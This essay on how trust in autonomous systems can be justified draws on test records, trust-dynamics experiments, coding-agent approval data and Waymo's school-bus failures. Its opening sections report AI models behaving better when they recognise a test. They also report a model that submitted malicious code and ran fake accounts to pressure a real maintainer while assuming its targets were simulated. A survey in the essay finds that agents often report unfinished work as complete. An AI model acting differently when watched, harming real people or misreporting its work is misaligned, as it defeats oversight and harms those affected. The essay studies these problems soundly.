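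Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, but then the results can lose most of their value. Suppose a model would misbehave in half of the situations a test presents, but never when it recognises the test. If it recognised no tests, its chance of passing ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If it recognised 96% of them, its chance of failing each one would be 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and its chance of passing all ten would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Ten clean tests would then be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

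The effect of recognising a test seems to vary. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

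A test can underestimate a system as well as overestimate it, depending on what the system takes the test to be about. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved them in opposite directions.

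Bad behaviour in a test still deserves attention, even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In replays of the incident, it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model says about simulations. This seems right, since a system that too readily decides people aren't real could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

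### Looking for the best explanation

For systems too new to have much of a record, Devitt recommends inference to the best explanation as well as induction. Induction means extending a pattern to further cases, while inference to the best explanation means working out what would account for it. A doctor uses the second kind of reasoning when she sees a rash, a fever and a recent insect bite and diagnoses an infection that fits all three.

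A clean record may have several explanations, and each leads us to expect something beyond the record. For example, a new driverless taxi might complete a 1,000-trip trial without a reported failure.

| Explanation of the clean trial | What else we should expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| The taxi drives well | Good results at night, in rain and on unfamiliar streets |
| The routes were easy | More errors as soon as the routes become harder |
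| Remote staff corrected its mistakes | Many requests for help, and worse results when help is slow |
| Nobody recorded the failures | Incidents in police files or on bus cameras that are missing from the company's log |
| The software behaves better in tests | Different results in ordinary use, or when the signs of a test change |

Another thousand trips on the same routes, with the same staff and the same log, would be consistent with every explanation in the table. A hundred trips in heavy rain, or a comparison with the police files, could help distinguish between some of them. Devitt's advice is therefore useful for deciding what evidence to collect, and it can save a great deal of testing. It can even help with her treacherous robot, which no ordinary test before the date would expose, because engineers could inspect its program or run it with the clock set forward.

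AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the incident from its test, but also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

One way to investigate such a question is to keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference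 to the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1, so recognising the test may not fully explain its better behaviour. But adding the line had a large effect on Fable 5.2, which better training alone wouldn't lead us to expect. These figures come from a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

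When no single experiment can settle the matter, an assessor can combine different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive fault of character that the company hasn't discovered. It draws on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the models' own training, and test results. Each alone supports only the conclusion that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

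Relying on several kinds of evidence works well only if they wouldn't all mislead for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, the test results would be weaker evidence than they appear. Experience with the earlier models would also be weaker evidence if those models had recognised their tests too and the company had relied on the results.

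Inference to the best explanation has a more general weakness, which philosophers call the problem of the bad lot. The best explanation on a list may be false because the true one isn't on the list. Before September 2025, someone listing the ways a driverless taxi could mishandle a school bus might have included failing to detect the bus or its lights. She would have been less likely to think of a car that detected the bus, stopped for it, and then drove past it to get out of its way. Searching for doubts and eliminating them one by one helps engineers only with the doubts they find.

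The problem is worst for the radically new systems Devitt has in mind. People judge whether an explanation is plausible by what they know of similar cases. An engineer who has investigated fifty braking failures has a good idea of what usually causes them. With a radically new system, she has fewer similar cases and has to extrapolate from older machines to judge what is plausible. Inference to the best explanation therefore can't fully make up for a short record, because it also depends on past experience.

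Identifying the best explanation for a good record also doesn't show how probable that explanation is. Someone deciding whether to use a rescue robot while a human crew stands by may need to be 99% sure that it will succeed. If she has five possible explanations for its clean trial, "it works well" could be the most probable at only 30%.

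## How people's trust changes with experience

Everyday users' trust in a machine changes as they watch it succeed and fail, even though few of them calculate a bound on its failure rate or list rival explanations for its good record. Psychologists and engineers have studied these changes since the 1980s, mostly in laboratory simulations, and AI companies can now observe some of them in millions of real sessions.

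### Calibrated trust

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's trust in an agent as *calibrated* when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. A person *over-trusts* a machine if she trusts it more than its abilities justify, and *under-trusts* it if she trusts it less than they justify. Devitt cites research on automated offshore drilling in which operators seem to have done both. Some stopped overseeing the system when other work competed for their attention, while others ignored the system and made less efficient decisions themselves.

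Trust can be calibrated without being rational. A passenger who trusts a taxi because it has a soothing voice may happen to be in an excellent one. Someone with good reasons can also be badly calibrated, for example if she judged how Waymo's cars behave around school buses by their record from before the faulty software release.

Calibration is hard to measure because trust and reliability are measured in different units. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a user marks her trust at 70 on a line from 0 ("I don't trust it at all") to 100 ("I trust it completely"). She may under-trust the aid, or she may think that 80% accuracy deserves a 70. Changes in ratings are therefore easier to interpret than the ratings themselves. Reliance is also distinct from trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe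 a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiment on changing trust in 1992, and Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled by hand or left on automatic. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after both faults.

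Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, a single fault can lower it for some time. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

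Operators' use of the automatic controls depended on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined these two factors with individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controls. An operator might trust a pump's automatic control fairly well but still run the pump by hand because she trusted herself more.

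Lee also found that operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Too much trust can therefore persist, because an operator who has stopped monitoring won't see the failures that would change her mind. Too little trust can also persist if the operator switches the automation off and never sees it succeed.

The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators learned to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent. This trust is reasonable because an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little.

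### A model of rising and falling trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which a person in effect keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. Her trust, between 0 and 1, is

α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight *s* to α and each failure adds a fixed weight *f* to β. If *s* and *f* are equal, her trust changes in the same way as a Bayesian estimate of the machine's success rate. If *f* is larger, failures carry more weight in her trust than in such an estimate.

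Guo and Yang use *s* = 20 and *f* = 50 as an illustration. Suppose a person starts with α = 60 and β = 40. The table shows her trust over twelve tasks, alongside the trust of someone who gives failures the same weight as successes.

| What has happened | Trust if *s* = 20, *f* = 50 | Trust if *s* = *f* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three successes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Then one failure | 0.57 | 0.67 |
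| Then eight successes | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The first person needs eight successes to make up for one failure, while the second needs only three. Even so, when the second person's trust is at 0.75, a failure lowers it by 0.083 and a success raises it by only 0.028. When a machine has mostly succeeded, a failure is more surprising than a success and should change a person's opinion more. The sharp drops in trust in Lee and Moray's plant therefore don't show that the operators overreacted.

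In the long run, trust in a machine with reliability *r* settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If a machine succeeds 90% of the time, a person who weights successes and failures equally will eventually rate it at 0.90. If she gives each success a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50, her rating will approach 18/(18 + 5), or about 0.78, and more experience will not close the gap. That rating is wrong as an estimate of the success rate, but it may be reasonable as a measure of her willingness to rely on the machine, because a failure harms her more than a success helps her.

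Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. Most participants gave failures more weight than successes.

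The participants also differed a good deal. Guo and Yang call those who fitted the model "Bayesian decision makers", those whose trust swung widely "oscillators", and those who hardly trusted the drones at any point "disbelievers". The first label is too favourable, since someone can fit the model perfectly while giving failures two and a half times the weight of successes.

In the model, trust becomes steadier with experience. After 100 tasks at 90% reliability, the first person in the table has a trust of about 0.78, and another failure lowers it by less than 0.02. This is sensible if the machine stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume. But if a software update made the machine fail every time, her modelled trust would take 27 failures in a row to fall below one half. Real users would surely notice sooner, so the model suits stable machines better than changing ones.

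### When equal errors count unequally

In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, trust departed more clearly from the evidence. Seventy-five people looked at a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, tried to pick out which of two pictures they had seen. After a first choice, they received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures again affected trust more than its successes did. But trust fell more after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong than if she had ignored the advice and got it right.

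People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a program that wrongly tells two identical patients that they have little risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors remove the polyps in time. The other doesn't have one and develops cancer. The program made the same mistake in both cases, so they are equally good evidence against it, but the second patient will probably lose more trust in it.

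A correct recommendation also raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. Yang and colleagues class this as a bias too, the contrast effect, but it is easier to defend, because an aid that is right when its user is wrong is more useful than one that is right only when the user needs no help.

### The abandoned algorithm and the faulty robot

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which participants saw forecasts made by a statistical algorithm, a person, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or to the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence more quickly in the algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.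 The researchers called this algorithm aversion. It is a form of under-trust, since the participants gave up money to avoid the better forecaster.

A year later, Paul Robinette and colleagues found the opposite problem. A robot guided people through a building, and the experimenters then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

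The two results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants had time to think and a human forecaster to turn to, while Robinette's had to act quickly in what seemed to be a fire. Some of Robinette's participants may also have followed the robot because they trusted the experimenters not to let it lead them into danger.

Recent work supports the first finding but complicates it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that trust in an AI system falls quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. They also stress that what people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements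 by similar amounts. People who say they distrust a system after it makes an error may therefore still follow its advice.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's behalf, provide much larger records of behaviour. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work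 by the agent.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users checked each action beforehand and so rarely needed to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when something went wrong. If so, experienced users' trust may well be rational. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which fits this account. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step.

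Habit could produce the same rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure proves little by itself. But in an experiment described in the same article, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding task, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

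Fifty safe requests are some evidence that the next will be safe, so it can be reasonable to read later ones less closely. But a person who approves requests without reading them will miss even an obvious warning. Habit explains only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment, where they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the article announced that from August 2026 an automatic check would replace these requests by default on several of its plans.

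Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

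People don't approve everything blindly, though. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of developers often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let it use the internet and connected tools that way. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action and on whether it fitted the task, but scrutiny also varied with time pressure, which isn't evidence about the agent. They warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

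A third possibility is that disappointed users leave. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If 50 of the other 80 give up and all 20 stay, the share who approve automatically doubles to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Departures could also lower the share, if people who trusted the agent too readily suffered a disaster and quit. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases from a rising average alone. They would have to follow the same people over time and compare those who stayed with those who left.

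The interruptions and rejected plans suggest that many experienced users still supervise their agents, but their approval of single actions looks much more like habit. Even attentive users can misjudge their own experience. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The study used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. But people who misjudge their results in this way will base their trust on a false impression of the tools' track record.

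### Does trust fall when machines surpass us?

Devitt conjectures that, with integrity held constant, trust rises with competence until the machine reaches a human level and then declines as its abilities go beyond what people can understand. She describes the relation as roughly quadratic. The simplest formula of that shape is

*T* = *M* − *k*(*C* − *H*)²,

where *T* is trust, *C* the machine's competence, *H* human competence, *M* the highest level of trust and *k* a positive constant. Devitt says that the idea needs empirical testing, but thinks that developers should have to show how people will go on trusting machines that surpass them.

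Devitt's main example is the AlphaGo move that surprised Lee Sedol. Go players normally build up a theory of their opponent. They may ask about the opponent's teachers and past games, and they watch how the opponent places stones. Lee had no such background for interpreting the program, so when it played a move no strong human would have expected, he couldn't tell how good it was. Devitt concludes that he could not have trusted the move at that moment.

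The example shows that a very capable machine can be hard to judge. But Lee was AlphaGo's opponent, facing a single move whose results he hadn't yet seen, while a user deciding whether to rely on a machine can usually look at how its earlier choices turned out. Pocket calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and hardly anyone trusts them less for it. Devitt could reply that people understand what a calculator is doing and can check its answers. That seems right, but it suggests that trust falls when people can't understand or check a machine, whether or not it is more competent than they are.

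Trust does not appear to be falling in current use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Its longest uninterrupted turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, as the models became more capable. They have shortened somewhat since, perhaps because the number of users doubled.

Heavy use alone doesn't establish trust, and software is unusually easy to check because a developer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of work. Coding agents are also better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often reported work as finished when it was incomplete or broken, so some of their caution is a response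 to ordinary failures.

The same developers' answers indirectly lend some support to Devitt's conjecture. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. These developers wanted to keep some control over the agent, as well as have it work reliably. A direct test would compare machines at several levels of competence, including some well above the best human experts, and separately vary how easily users can check the results. If trust fell at the highest levels of competence even when checking was easy, Devitt would be right that very high competence itself reduces trust.

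## Why one person seldom has enough reasons

A user's experience covers only the tasks she has given a machine and the conditions in which she has used it. For anything else, she has to depend on other people. Devitt thinks that even specialists have to do this when a system is complex.

### The argument from complexity

Devitt gives the example of a ScanEagle, an unmanned aircraft, that maps coastal areas with a hyperspectral sensor. The sensor measures light in many narrow wavelength bands, which helps analysts tell kinds of seabed or plant apart. One person might be able to confirm the aircraft's location and check that the sensor is working, but not judge whether the map is any good. A marine biologist who could judge the map might not know how to calibrate the sensor.

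Her argument has five steps:

1. To trust a system explicitly, a person needs sufficient reasons that cover the whole system.
2. If the system is complex, no one person has such reasons.
3. A team of people with different knowledge can have them jointly.
4. If the team is trustworthy, its reasons can also serve people outside it.
5. People should therefore judge complex systems through trustworthy teams.

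The argument is unclear about what counts as having a reason. If it means having examined the evidence oneself, an outsider who relies on the team couldn't trust the system explicitly either. If it includes having reasons to believe other people, one person can have enough reasons after all, because the team's word may provide them. Devitt needs a principle that connects the evidence some people have with what others may reasonably believe.

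### Relying on other people's evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, proposes that a person has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. She is epistemically dependent when her belief rests on reasons that other people have and she lacks. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

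Hardwig thinks rejecting the principle leads to a paradox. As a society's knowledge grows, each member can examine a smaller share of the evidence, so without the principle its members would become less rational. The principle also answers Reid's worry that most people can find few reasons of their own.

In Hardwig's view, a person who relies on an expert has reasons to think the expert has done the necessary work, but those reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. A passenger who learns that an engineer has tested an aircraft, for example, does not strengthen the case that it is safe. The chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If everyone in a company believes the brakes work only because a colleague said so, nobody has tested them and the belief has no support.

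Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then divided into five groups to examine more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

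Hardwig represents such cases as a chain of five people. Applied to Devitt's aircraft, it might look like this:

- Ann knows that the aircraft recorded its position correctly.
- Ben knows that the sensor measured the light correctly.
- Carla knows that, if Ann is right, each image shows the stretch of coast marked on it.
- Dan knows that, if Ben and Carla are right, the map shows correctly where the seagrass grows.
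- Eve, who manages the coast, relies on Dan.

Dan and Eve both believe that the map is correct, but neither has seen the position records or the calibration results. Hardwig suggests that either Dan and Eve know the map is correct "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the five people together know it.

In 1991, Hardwig added a matching principle for knowledge, that anyone who knows that another person knows something knows it too. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that this is almost trivial. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if Carla knows that Ann knows the position, she can infer that the position is correct. It is harder to explain how Carla could know that Ann knows it. Kappel observes that members of real research projects often can't establish that their colleagues did their parts properly, so they have to trust them. He suggests that this trust can support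 knowledge if it is discriminating and responds to signs of trouble. For example, Carla might normally believe Ann's reports but stop if two of them put the aircraft in different places at the same time.

Users of machines have a further difficulty, because they rarely meet the experts they depend on. A patient can question her doctor, but few drivers know who designed their brakes. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes trust in engineers as linear but indirect, meaning that the user relies on the technology and presumes that unidentified engineers designed it with suitable care. Engineers' professional qualifications give her some general reason to presume this, but don't show that anyone tested a particular brake.

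### What each party knows

Designers know what a machine is meant to do and what they assumed when they built it. A bystander could see Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, but it took someone who knew the software to explain why. Designers are less likely to know about assumptions they made without noticing.

The engineers who test and maintain a machine know which faults have appeared, which software each vehicle was running and what the tests left out. Waymo needed records of this to trace the fault to its August release. But engineers may have seen the machine only in conditions that somebody thought to test.

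Operators and users know the conditions in which an autonomous system works, and they see near misses. They also invent workarounds. If a warehouse worker always pushes a robot past one awkward corner, the robot may finish every delivery and the manufacturer may never learn that it gets stuck.

Regulators can compare firms and demand evidence that companies would rather keep private. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, similarly explains that formal security evaluations, such as those under the international Common Criteria, give buyers structured evidence from a third party because no buyer can fully understand a complex product alone. But regulators often see only what companies report and what other people complain about.

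These groups also worry about different things. In *Trust Me?*, McGarry (2021) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed trust in autonomous systems. One said that regulators worry about drones falling out of the sky or landing in the wrong place. Another worried about how much blame a human controller would bear. A developer of a recommendation system was concerned with balancing privacy against efficiency. McGarry concludes that trust is a "distributed concern". The workshop is weak evidence about regulators, since its participants came from universities, industry and the media, but it suggests that a team can notice questions a single specialist would miss.

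### What the school district found

The Austin school district had evidence that Waymo lacked or had not acted on. In 2024 the district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, and citations for illegal passing began soon afterwards. After the incident in Atlanta, the district reviewed its footage and found Waymo's cars passing its own buses. The assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the bus drivers had reported this. The district might have missed it without the cameras.

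A district letter in NHTSA's file puts the rate at 1.5 violations a week. Five of the 19 incidents it reports happened after 5 November 2025, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student was still in the road.

Waymo nevertheless said in early December that it believed its fixes were sufficient, and declined the district's request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That month the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed, a district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The tests may have left out something that the cars encountered around buses in ordinary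 traffic.

The case does not fit part of Hardwig's account well. He holds that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good, unless she has grounds to think the expert is biased or dishonest. The district's staff knew far less than Waymo about self-driving software, but they could disagree without accusing anyone of bad faith because they had direct evidence about whether cars were still passing buses. Hardwig could answer that this evidence made them the experts on that question. That seems right, but it means that nobody is the expert on every question about a system, and that people should defer to different parties on different questions.

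It also suggests an addition to Devitt's teams. She names regulators, designers, engineers and users, though she leaves the list open. The district did not build, operate or regulate the taxis, and its evidence did not come from riding in them. A team that assesses a system in public places should therefore include people who are affected by the system but did not choose to use it. The NTSB did something similar when it made both Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation.

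### When one person has enough reasons

Devitt's claim that no one person has enough reasons to trust an autonomous system is too strong for many everyday ones, such as a map application that has guided its user to the right place two hundred times.

Nickel proposes two conditions for warranted trust in an automated system, and a user's own experience can satisfy the first. She needs support for expecting the system to do the task adequately, which may come from having seen it do so, from the judgement of her peers, or from the designers' commitment to take her interests into account. The second condition is that she would find the system's reasons for what it does relevant and strong enough, given her own interests, if she knew them and thought about them, though she doesn't have to know them.

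A regular Waymo passenger in October 2025 might easily have met the condition about experience. But the car's reason for driving past a stopped school bus was that the bus seemed to be in the way, and few passengers would think that reason strong enough to justify passing children in the road. Her trust in how the car handled school buses would therefore have been unwarranted. Ordinary rides would have given her no sign of this, and someone had to investigate the software to find out.

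Personal experience is also inadequate when failures are rare and serious. A passenger who takes two rides a day for ten years completes 7,300 rides. If all of them go well, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is 3/7,300, or about one in 2,400 rides. A bound that low is reassuring for missed turnings but not for fatal crashes. She can learn much more from Waymo's record of 271 million miles, but then she depends on the people who counted the crashes. One person can have enough reasons when a task is frequent and its failures are minor and easy to notice. When serious failures are rare, she will normally need other people's evidence, even if she never asks how the machine works.

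### Knowing the parts but not the whole

A team can have an expert on every component and still miss how the components affect one another. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Good designers make sure that most of these pairs don't interact, but experts on single parts can't confirm this by working separately.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, warns that autonomous systems inherit their components' weaknesses and may acquire new ones when engineers combine components with different functions. It adds that coordination between a system and its human operator can create further failures. Waymo's cars had both kinds of problem. The fault in the August release came from an older feature combined with new predictions. In the January 2026 incident in Austin, the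 car drove past the bus after a remote assistant answered its question wrongly. An expert on the car's software and an expert on training assistants might each have found nothing wrong, because the failure was in what the car did with a mistaken answer.

For a team to have sufficient reasons jointly, every part needs someone who understands it, and someone must also be responsible for how the parts, including the people, work together. In the map example, Carla and Dan take on that responsibility. A team of only Ann and Ben would have good position records and good light measurements, but no grounds for trusting the map.

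### Whether a team knows more than its members

Evidence may also exist within a group without reaching the person who needs it. In 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction, killing dozens of workers. Nickel recounts that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended a type of cantilever design beyond its earlier uses without sufficient testing. Workers and engineers on the site saw growing signs of strain, but Cooper, who had the expertise to interpret those signs, was out of touch with the people there.

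Wilholt, in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, argues that a research group's trustworthiness depends on how its members share and process information and maintain trust in one another, as well as on how trustworthy each member is. For example, two bridge-building teams might have equally skilled and honest members. If site workers on one team can telephone the designer and stop the work, while those on the other file reports that sit in an office until the end of the month, the first team deserves more trust.

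This doesn't require the team to have a mind of its own. Between them, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan have all the evidence about the map. The team adds only a way of bringing that evidence together, which may be good or bad however able the members are. It makes little practical difference to Eve whether we say that the team knows the map is correct or that Dan knows it vicariously, because either way she needs reason to think that each person did the work and that the results reached Dan.

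Kappel quotes Hardwig's view that scientists who work together "must both trust each other and be worthy of that trust". In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) denies that they must trust each other. For Machery, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this sense, although they miss more often than they hit. Machery also quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that he had made them up. Machery advises her to carry on by relying on colleagues when she has genuine evidence of their competence and intentions.

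This is good advice for research, where a team can treat a result as provisional, but it is less helpful to a team deciding whether a rescue robot may lift children. The engineers of Ariane 5 were presumably competent and trying to do their job well, and the rocket still broke up. Colleagues who can check a report can start by relying on it in Machery's sense and then check it. If nobody else can check it, the team has to either assume the report is well founded or decline to vouch for the machine.

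### Passing trust to other people

Devitt hopes that people outside the team can use its judgement without repeating its work. She writes that others are justified in trusting something if and only if they trust the person who vouches for it, and that they don't need to have dealt with it themselves. But trusting that person is neither necessary nor sufficient for being justified in trusting the thing.

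First, someone can trust the person who vouches for a machine without being justified in trusting the machine. A man may trust his brother-in-law, who sells harvesting robots but knows nothing about them. Requiring good reason to trust the person rules out this example, but not all others. In November 2025, an employee of the Austin school district might have had good reason to trust Waymo's engineers when they said the updates were in place. But after she saw the new footage, she was no longer justified in trusting the cars near school buses.

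Second, someone can be justified in trusting a machine without trusting the person who vouches for it. A farmer may think the dealer is a liar and still have good reason to trust the robot, because an agricultural college has tested it and published the results. Devitt could reply that the farmer trusts the college instead, but then the claim is only that an outsider with no experience of the machine needs some good source, not necessarily the person vouching for it. It would be better to claim that the outsider is justified if she has good reason to trust a source about this use of the machine and has no stronger evidence against it.

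Confidence also tends to fall as trust passes along a chain. Suppose that Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan each have a 95% chance of having done their part properly, independently of one another. The chance that all four did so is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

To raise this to 0.99, each of them would need a chance of about 0.9975. If one of them has made a mistake, the map may still happen to be right, but the team's argument no longer supports it. So Eve can't take Dan's confidence in his own step as her confidence in the map. She could ask another specialist about Dan, but, as Hardwig notes, checking one expert with another only extends her dependence on experts.

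Even with these corrections, Devitt's argument shows only that people can judge complex systems through teams. Whether they should depends on what else is available. For a new aircraft or a driverless taxi, a team's judgement is often the best option, because the user can't inspect the whole system and has seen too little of its performance. For a machine that occasionally drops a pepper, the user may find it easier to try it herself.

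### Who answers for the judgement

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody has all the evidence. After the Quebec disaster, people mostly blamed Cooper, and the public lost some confidence in engineers. Many newly qualified Canadian engineers still receive a ring as a reminder of their duty to society. Nickel contrasts the Quebec case with more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, after which people distrusted companies and government bodies instead of, or as well as, engineers. He thinks this is partly because the state and large organisations have taken on more responsibility for technological risk.

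When responsibility is spread this widely, people may blame whoever was nearest to the failure. One of McGarry's participants cited research showing that people blame a human supervisor more when an autonomous system makes a mistake. An account of the January incident in Austin was headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026), although the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause. The assistant did give the wrong answer, but somebody had also decided that one reply from an assistant in another state would be enough to send the car past the bus.

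To reach a verdict, a team also has to decide how to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing something real, which no specialist's evidence can settle. Wilholt points out that any method of inquiry has to strike this balance, and that the right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be.

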